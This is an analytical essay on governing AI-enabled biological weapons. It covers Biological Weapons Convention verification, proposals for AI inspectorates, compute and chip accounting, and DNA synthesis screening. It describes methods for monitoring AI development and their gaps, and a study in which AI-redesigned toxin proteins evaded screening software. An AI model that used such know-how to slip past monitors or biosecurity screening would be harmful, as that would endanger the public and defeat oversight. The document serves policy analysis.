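Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Western governments never learned for certain what had happened to the Soviet military laboratories.

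From 1995, the parties tried to strengthen the treaty by negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have bound the states that joined it. A 1999 draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, contained articles on declarations, consultation and a permanent organisation. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations.

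In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American defence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that it only had to make cheating riskier and more expensive. They had a reasonable case, since a government that must hide a programme from visitors has to spend money and trust more people with the secret. The American objection also had substance, because a laboratory can destroy a microbe in minutes and grow it again from a trace, so inspectors cannot account for it by weight as they can with uranium.

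In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) of the Center for European Policy Analysis uses this difficulty to argue against any new agreement on AI. He recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can also grow dangerous microbes, and says that checking from a distance is hard without the other state's consent. He cites as a warning the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, which followed a misreading of satellite images and soil samples. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the American allegation concerned an ingredient of nerve gas, not a biological weapon. It still shows that a government can make a serious mistake when it infers a purpose from equipment and samples.

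AI makes one part of the problem worse, because a state can do design work on ordinary computers that factory inspectors would not think to examine. The later stages are still physical, so traditional inspections would keep much of their value even against a programme that relied heavily on AI.

The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons. This mechanism covers the use of weapons, so an investigation begins only after a suspected attack. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked António Guterres in October 2026 to review the mechanism's rules, whose core has not changed since 1990. A review could modernise the mechanism, but it could also give governments that dislike its independence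 a chance to limit it.

### The working group and the 2027 review conference

The parties to the Convention did not negotiate on verification for two decades after 2001. The 2022 review conference ended this gap by creating a working group to strengthen the Convention. One of the group's seven topics is compliance and verification, and the others include scientific developments, national laws and cooperation on peaceful biology. The group works by consensus, so any party can block its report.

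Progress has been slow. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December 2025 session ended without a final report. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports only "modest progress" on the last day of the next session, in February 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the Convention's meetings since 2006, wrote both CBW Events reports for a network of non-governmental organisations.

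At the start of the BWC Working Group's August 2026 session, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, told delegates that researchers had just used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and that governance might fall behind such abilities. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates then spent most of the week on export restrictions, who may donate to a trust fund and the wording of individual paragraphs. On the first day, several delegations declined to confirm text they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

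CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the week. That figure overstates the progress, because all the agreement is provisional until the parties accept the whole document, and the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, such as the role of consensus in any new bodies. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

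The draft would set up another working group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not provide for inspectors even if all parties agreed to it. It would also create a body to review scientific developments and report every year. That body could be useful for AI because the parties could regularly examine what new models can do in biology instead of waiting five years for the next review conference.

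The working group's tenth and last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). The annual meeting of the parties follows on 14–16 December and is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Using the Protocol might rescue the scientific advice and the investigation of attacks, but it bans only the use of weapons, so it is poorly suited to rules about making them.

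### Trump's proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025, exactly a year before Amodei's speech, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no design, budget or timetable.

Part of such a system could plausibly be built. Parties are supposed to file yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks. A model could read these filings in every language and compare them with scientific papers, purchases, trade records and satellite images. It could point analysts to a laboratory that had stopped publishing, or to a factory whose purchases did not match its stated products. Analysts already do this kind of work by hand, but there are too few of them.

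A model can analyse only the information it gets. Many parties don't file declarations, and a government with a secret weapons programme would file a false one. Peaceful and hostile work often use the same equipment, so a system sensitive enough to find a hidden programme would probably also flag many innocent laboratories. AI could help choose where to send inspectors, but they would still have to visit, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do so.

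Trust is also a difficulty, because Russia and China would hardly accept an accusation from a model trained by an American company without at least examining the model and its data. On the day Amodei spoke, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами* (2026). Other governments have reason to doubt the offer, given the Soviet record and Russia's objections in Geneva. But the American delegation's doubts about binding measures in August 2026 make it harder to test whether Russia is sincere.

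Trump's system would use AI to check on work in biology. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would also need a separate way to check what AI developers and their customers do. Bengio made a related point to the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that countries may not trust each other, so agreements on AI need new verification technology. He said researchers were working on both software and hardware for this.

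### The forms a new ban could take

Any separate ban carries a legal risk, because lawyers can argue that what it prohibits was lawful before. A government caught with an AI-designed weapon might claim that the Convention had never covered it, and another might claim that the next new technology needs its own ban. The Convention's general purpose criterion rules out both arguments, but a treaty that singled out one method could revive them.

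Careful wording can reduce the risk. Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that AI must never lower barriers to acquiring or using "prohibited weapons", wording that treats the weapons as already banned and focuses on access to them. Resolution 1540 states that nothing in it alters the parties' duties under the Convention. A new text could combine this kind of clause with wording like Guterres's.

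The 2027 review conference could adopt an agreed understanding that "develop" includes hostile design work on a computer, and that the duty to prevent in Article IV extends to reasonable safeguards on AI models. The parties used this method in 1996 to close an apparent gap. The Convention's main articles don't expressly prohibit the use of biological weapons, so that year's review conference declared that use would violate Article I, reasoning that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. An understanding needs no ratification, and because it interprets the existing ban, it does not imply that AI-made weapons were ever legal.

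The objection is that adding a sentence on AI would require consensus. The parties might agree to confirm that the Convention covers AI, because that would change almost nothing. But a sentence about what governments must require of AI companies would face the same disputes that have held up the working group. A formal amendment would not need unanimity, because under Article XI it takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of parties has accepted it, as NTI explains. However, the states that refused would keep the old text, so the parties would owe one another different duties.

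Talks on other weapons give little reason to expect a quick new treaty. In 1995 governments agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, which is a good precedent for a narrow rule against a single use of a technology. They could not reach consensus on landmines, so supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty outside the UN process, and the United States did not ratify it, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference settled for two more years of talks on rules that may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). An AI-bioweapons ban should be easier because no government openly defends biological weapons, but a duty on AI companies would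 face much of the same opposition.

A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could apply to every UN member, including states such as Israel that have not joined the Convention. It could also be adopted quickly. President George W. Bush asked for an anti-proliferation resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously seven months later. The Council said then that it might take further decisions. It could now require states to impose safeguards on AI models that give substantial help with biological weapons, or add such models to Resolution 1540's definition of related materials.

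With a new resolution, fifteen governments would again be making law for all the others. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, found that some distrust remained after the negotiation of Resolution 1540, even though the drafters had dealt with many of the concerns, perhaps because of the process more than the text. Governments that distrust a rule are likely to enforce it half-heartedly. The United States, which rejected global regulation of AI at the September 2026 meeting, could also veto a new resolution. A resolution might still pass if it let each government choose its own safeguards, but it could then be as vague as paragraph 3 is now.

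The US and China could issue a joint statement on AI and biological weapons, modeled on the Biden–Xi declaration of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Most developers of the leading models are based in these two countries, which could negotiate the statement through the dialogue on AI they announced in September 2026. Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to begin, which conflicts with Amodei's choice of audience.

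Lewis is also sceptical of a bilateral agreement. He writes that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, and that China seems to believe it can manage the risk without slowing down. He also suspects that China might negotiate to hold back American companies, as it once proposed limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own. A ban on AI-made biological weapons offers little room for that tactic because neither country would lose a permitted capability, but negotiations over how to inspect each other's developers would offer much more.

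The nuclear comparison is also limited because each president can keep the promise by giving orders to those who run his own arsenal, but neither controls what people ask a chatbot or do with an open-weight model after downloading it. Both governments have already renounced biological weapons under the Convention, so a declaration that they won't use AI to make them would add little. It would add more if each government promised to require safeguards from its own developers.

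**A duty on developers in national law** would directly fill the gap shown in the table. A legislature could require developers to test whether a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, to keep safeguards in proportion to the result, and to report serious misuse. A company that ignored the duty would face penalties even if it never knew of a particular weapon maker. Article IV of the Convention and paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 give governments a reason to pass such a law, and no foreign government can veto it.

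One objection to strict rules is that they could block legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions about how a virus spreads as an attacker. A company under strict rules could also lose customers to a foreign rival under lax ones, and an open-weight model published abroad would remain available to anyone. Lewis would add that the rules address the wrong stage. He considers biological weapons easy to make and hard to use, and he argues that AI doesn't change the reasons against using them. He understates the record of use, which includes Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War and the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that making a working weapon was not easy even for a well-funded group. If a lack of know-how was part of what stopped it, a model that supplies that know-how deserves attention before anyone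 tries to use a weapon.

National laws would still not cover foreign rivals or foreign open-weight models. An international agreement could help by obliging every government to place the same minimum duty on developers in its territory.

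## Proposals for international inspection of AI, and how nuclear and chemical inspection work

If governments all placed the same minimum duty on AI developers, each would want to know whether the others were enforcing it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether its members comply. In 2023, OpenAI suggested inspectors for AI, based on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs.

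### OpenAI's inspection body

Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They were concerned with "superintelligence", future AI far more capable than even a system with the full range of human abilities. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could:

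- inspect AI systems and require audits
- test whether the systems comply with safety standards
- limit how widely developers deploy them
- impose security requirements

The founders didn't specify a threshold or say what the authority could do if a state refused it entry. They thought the idea might be workable because computing power and energy use could be tracked. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

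They also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 was similar.

OpenAI expected two preliminary stages: companies would voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme, then individual countries would put it into law. The voluntary stage has begun on a small scale. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

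Altman made the nuclear comparison again in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like an IAEA" that could act rapidly (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up.

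In July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. The offer of access resembles part of the nuclear bargain, in which countries that accept IAEA safeguards also expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train frontier models.

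By September the request had become less specific. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory American rules and promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. That phrase could describe national regulators using similar tests, without international inspectors.

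OpenAI still wants international coordination, and its leaders still want an organisation that could help slow the development of frontier AI. But neither the June plan nor Lehane's article repeats the 2023 proposal for powers to inspect and audit. One possible reason is that the American government opposes a global regulator.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*,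 2026) that his plan was compatible with Amodei's and Altman's ideas, but that "we needed something concrete rather than abstract".

The scheme would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that passes certain thresholds on them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the review has proved reliable, a frontier model must pass it before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
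4. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

The review would cover biological threats, cybersecurity and signs of deception. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that he worried about new biosecurity threats but that "the models aren't good enough yet", though they might be in a couple of years. A month earlier he had joined the warning that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on many questions. Both statements can be true if good answers don't yet give much help to someone making a biological weapon, but it is unclear how urgent he thinks the biological tests are.

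Hassabis addresses the proposal to the US government but hopes it will lead to shared international standards. Foreign companies' main reason to comply would be access to American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that Chinese rivals would defer to an American body, and notes that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Market access would also be a weak incentive for developers of open-weight models, which Hassabis would include, because Americans can download a free model even if its developer ignores the American market.

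His standards body would examine the models that developers bring to it. As he describes it, the body would not search for undeclared models, whereas undeclared activity is a large part of what concerns nuclear inspectors. He also wants it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". To do that, it would have to know what they were training as well as what they planned to release.

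Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Hassabis has since handed over daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026).

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, two weeks after Hassabis's essay. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

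The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Pachocki signed, as did Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, and Sutskever, who has left OpenAI for his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Only individuals signed, and although a chief executive's signature comes close to a company's endorsement, it does not commit the company to anything.

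They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (using AI to build better AI). They did not ask for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi interprets the request as a call to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now.

The statement doesn't specify the tools, and Fortune (2026) calls its language "notably careful and slightly vague". The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that slows down while its rivals speed up loses its position and makes the world little safer, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down together helps only if each side can see whether the others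 are keeping it. This suggests that the tools would have to include an agreed measure of progress and a way to check rivals' figures.

Inspectors have solved versions of this problem before, by finding something physical to count.

### Nuclear safeguards count kilograms

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Each country declares what material it has, where it is and how the relevant plants are designed. Plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find.

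The method is bookkeeping by weight. For each area of a plant and each accounting period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A result far from zero may mean a bad measurement, an undeclared loss or a theft. To decide how large a gap matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of such an amount within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year if it needs much more processing.

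These figures are based on convention as much as on physics. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the American environmental group NRDC, argued in the 1990s that a skilled weapon designer needs far less material and that the IAEA should cut its thresholds to about an eighth.

Weighing also has limits. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Using both, inspectors can confirm that material stayed where it was, even when nobody can weigh it precisely.

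Safeguards failed more seriously in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while its declared material was under inspection. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which applies only in countries that accept it. Those countries disclose much more about their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of undeclared work.

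In North Korea, nuclear accounting exposed a false declaration but didn't stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992, inspectors' samples didn't match the country's declaration about its plutonium. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors could only report the false declaration to the Security Council, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

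Another problem with using the IAEA as a model for AI is that its full safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Because those two countries lead in AI, an AI inspectorate would have to inspect them more fully than the IAEA does.

American and Soviet arms control may be a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and each group checked what left the factory. Both sides accepted this because each got the same access it gave the other.

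### The Chemical Weapons Convention counts tonnes and visits factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every party, including the great powers. It uses the same general purpose criterion as the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also gives inspectors schedules, which are lists of chemicals sorted by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

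| Schedule | Examples | Ordinary use | Main limits and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Very little | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection. |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Moderate, for example in inks and dyes | For most of the list, plants declare above 1 tonne a year and are open to inspection above 10 tonnes. |
| 3 | Phosgene | Very large, for example in plastics | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200 tonnes. |

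Governments send yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to some of the plants. The inspectors compare records and equipment with the declaration, can take samples, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industrial visits a year. It also watched governments destroy their declared stocks, which totalled about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors could count the shells and containers in these stocks as well as the tonnes.

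Any party can also request a challenge inspection, at very short notice, of any place in another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment and protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in arms control, but no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses another and finds nothing suffers politically, and it may face an inspection in return.

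Inspection can miss small amounts. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule at the time. Britain blamed Russia. The OPCW had certified the year before that Russia's declared stocks were destroyed. The parties added the Novichok family to Schedule 1 in 2019. Using the agent was illegal even before that, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, but accounting that measures chemicals in tonnes could not have detected an amount small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

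### What inspectors could count for AI

AI has nothing quite like plutonium, but training a frontier model requires a great deal of equipment. A rough calculation shows how much:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, which many developers used for their 2023 and 2024 models, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and would draw about 15 megawatts. The largest current projects use many times more power, and their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites.

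Chips are easiest to count where they are made. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could start with a register of serial numbers and require a report of each sale. Tracking the chips after they are sold is harder. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, despite American export controls. That estimate is far less precise than nuclear material accounting requires.

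Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. This can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not what it is being used for.

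Checking a training run is much harder. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described one method in 2023. The developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model and records a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors later pick random stretches of the training and repeat the calculations to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. They don't have to repeat everything, because if 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 of them leaves only about a 5% chance of missing every false one. But the inspectors need computers that both sides trust, and the developer has to let them work with its most valuable secrets. The method also can't check a run on undeclared chips.

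*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone breaking the rules would have to get past all six at once. But the study covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or properly tested many of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, although some agreements would first require new equipment inside data centres.

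Governments could begin now with crude checks: registering chip sales, locating large data centres, comparing their power use with their owners' declarations, and protecting employees who report violations. These would probably catch a company or country that secretly built a very large training site. Governments can't yet reliably confirm what a rival's chips are computing without seeing information the rival wants to protect. In July 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry wrote that the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development.

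Even with good measurements, a fixed compute limit would go out of date. Unlike the critical mass of plutonium, the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in two years. As models at the limit became more capable, more of the models it was meant to catch would fall below it. Hassabis avoids this problem by using benchmarks to define a frontier model, but this requires access to a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it.

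### Why counting works badly for biological misuse

According to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026), Altman said in a speech in New Delhi that there would be "extremely capable biomodels available open-source", and offered this as an "obvious example" of a danger. An inspectorate like the IAEA would be poorly placed to deal with that danger.

Many biological design tools are much smaller than frontier AI models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the protein model it released in 2021, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. That took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, less than one three-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the efficiency assumed in the calculation above, 16 H100s could do the same training in less than six days. AlphaFold isn't a weapon, but it shows that an important biological model can require very little equipment.

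A lower threshold would not solve this. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This is about as strict as any serious proposal, but a cluster just below the limit could still train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 within a week. If the limit were lower still, inspectors would be visiting university departments and hospitals. The companies don't want such broad coverage either. OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempts everything below its threshold, Hassabis exempts non-frontier models from start-ups and academia, and Lehane wants rules only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems.

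Open weights defeat the accounting in another way. The nuclear equation works because removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and the copy fits on an ordinary storage drive. After a public release there may be thousands of copies, and running or altering one takes far fewer chips than training the model did. An inspector could confirm that a developer had followed every rule during training and still know nothing about who was using the model a year later.

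Inspectors would also miss biological misuse of a large hosted model, because the user may need only a few conversations, which make no visible difference to a data centre's power use. The company could find those conversations in its own records, and an inspector could check whether it looks for them. That would be an audit of safeguards, more like the OPCW's visits to factories than the weighing of plutonium. It would also raise questions about the privacy of other users' conversations.

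Inspection of frontier developers would still have some value for biosecurity, because their models are likely to be the first to give novices serious help. If inspectors could hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards worked, or make a slowdown credible, governments would gain time to prepare vaccines, detectors and controls on materials. How much time they gained would depend on how quickly others reached the same capability with less equipment. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier eventually.

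Synthetic DNA is easier to track than an AI model. Companies make it to order and ship it to a named customer, so they can check the sequence and keep a record of the order.

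## The joint call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders

In June 2026 the heads of four AI companies asked the US Congress to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter that appeared late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two American think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, Quartz (2026) reports.

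The letter's signatories want Congress to make screening mandatory "in the United States", and they mention no treaty, UN body or foreign government. The law would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, or the machines for making them, and would place no new duties on AI developers.

### The letter's text and signatories

The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), contains three demands on suppliers and machine makers:

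- They should check each request for "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous microbes or toxins.
- They should confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything.
- Suppliers should record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check.

Checking orders one at a time can miss a sequence that looks harmless alone but worrying beside another order, and investigators can connect the two only if records are kept. The signatories add that people are less likely to misuse their orders if they know the orders can be traced. They urged Congress to act "this session" and asked the states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

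The signatories repeat the claim that models outperform virologists on technical questions, but they call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They write that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which helps explain why people with different views of AI signed. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who argues that AI is a "normal technology", signed alongside executives who warn of losing control of it. Other signatories include David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, and Jonas Sandbrink, the biosecurity researcher who distinguished the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools. People from several DNA makers also signed, including Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience and Jason Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies.

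Some signatories have an interest in the outcome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that the executives' own technology had helped create the threat. If Congress mandates screening, AI companies get a safeguard that another industry has to operate. DNA makers that already screen would also gain, because their cheaper rivals would have to start. Neither interest makes screening a bad idea, and scientists had recommended it long before ChatGPT. But the long list of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes many of the experts whom journalists would normally ask for a second opinion.

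### How a supplier screens an order

Practice varies between companies, but in outline a supplier works through six steps:

1. An order arrives, usually online, as a file containing the sequence the customer wants.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern.
3. The supplier checks the customer: whether the person and the institution exist, and whether the institution does this kind of work.
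4. If the software finds a match, a trained employee reviews it and may ask what the customer plans to do.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious one to the authorities.
6. The supplier keeps a record.

The comparison is the hardest part, because a match depends on what the software counts as similar. The US government's 2024 framework gave one definition, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes. For each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, the software looked for the most similar known sequence. If that sequence belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, the order needed review, unless the stretch was identical to a sequence in an unregulated organism. The framework made this exception because dangerous and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes.

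A match proves little by itself, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus. The customer check therefore matters as much as the software.

### The *Science* study of AI-redesigned proteins

Comparison with known sequences catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles something in the database. AI tools can design proteins not found in nature, and some of these might act like a known toxin despite having a quite different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested how well screening software detects such proteins, in a Microsoft-led study that *Science* published in October 2025. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, later signed the June letter.

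The researchers started from 72 proteins of concern and used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools of the kind suppliers use. They also used software to predict which versions were most likely to work as the originals did. They did all of this on computers and did not make any of the redesigned proteins.

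The tools recognised the original proteins well but differed widely on the redesigned ones, and one flagged only about a quarter of them. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on updates before publishing. The updated tools flagged on average about 97% of the redesigned versions that looked most likely to work.

That figure covers only the versions a computer predicted to be likeliest, and an undetected version might do nothing in a laboratory. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The study is good evidence that the software had a gap and that its makers could narrow it within months. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the gap posed, and it can't show how well the updated tools would handle better design software.

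Design software has since improved. The Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. The newspaper concludes that screening needs a permanent maintenance budget, because a screening tool that passes a test today may fail one next year.

Regulators had begun to respond to the same problem. The 2024 American standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. The new test is better but much harder to apply, since biologists often can't tell from a sequence alone what a protein will do. The government had promised guidance on how to apply it, but Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance had still not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

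### Which of the existing rules are binding

Private companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that chemists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and that private groups wrote the first screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s. It describes American policy since then as a series of reactive steps. Most of those steps, and most measures by other governments, created no legal duty.

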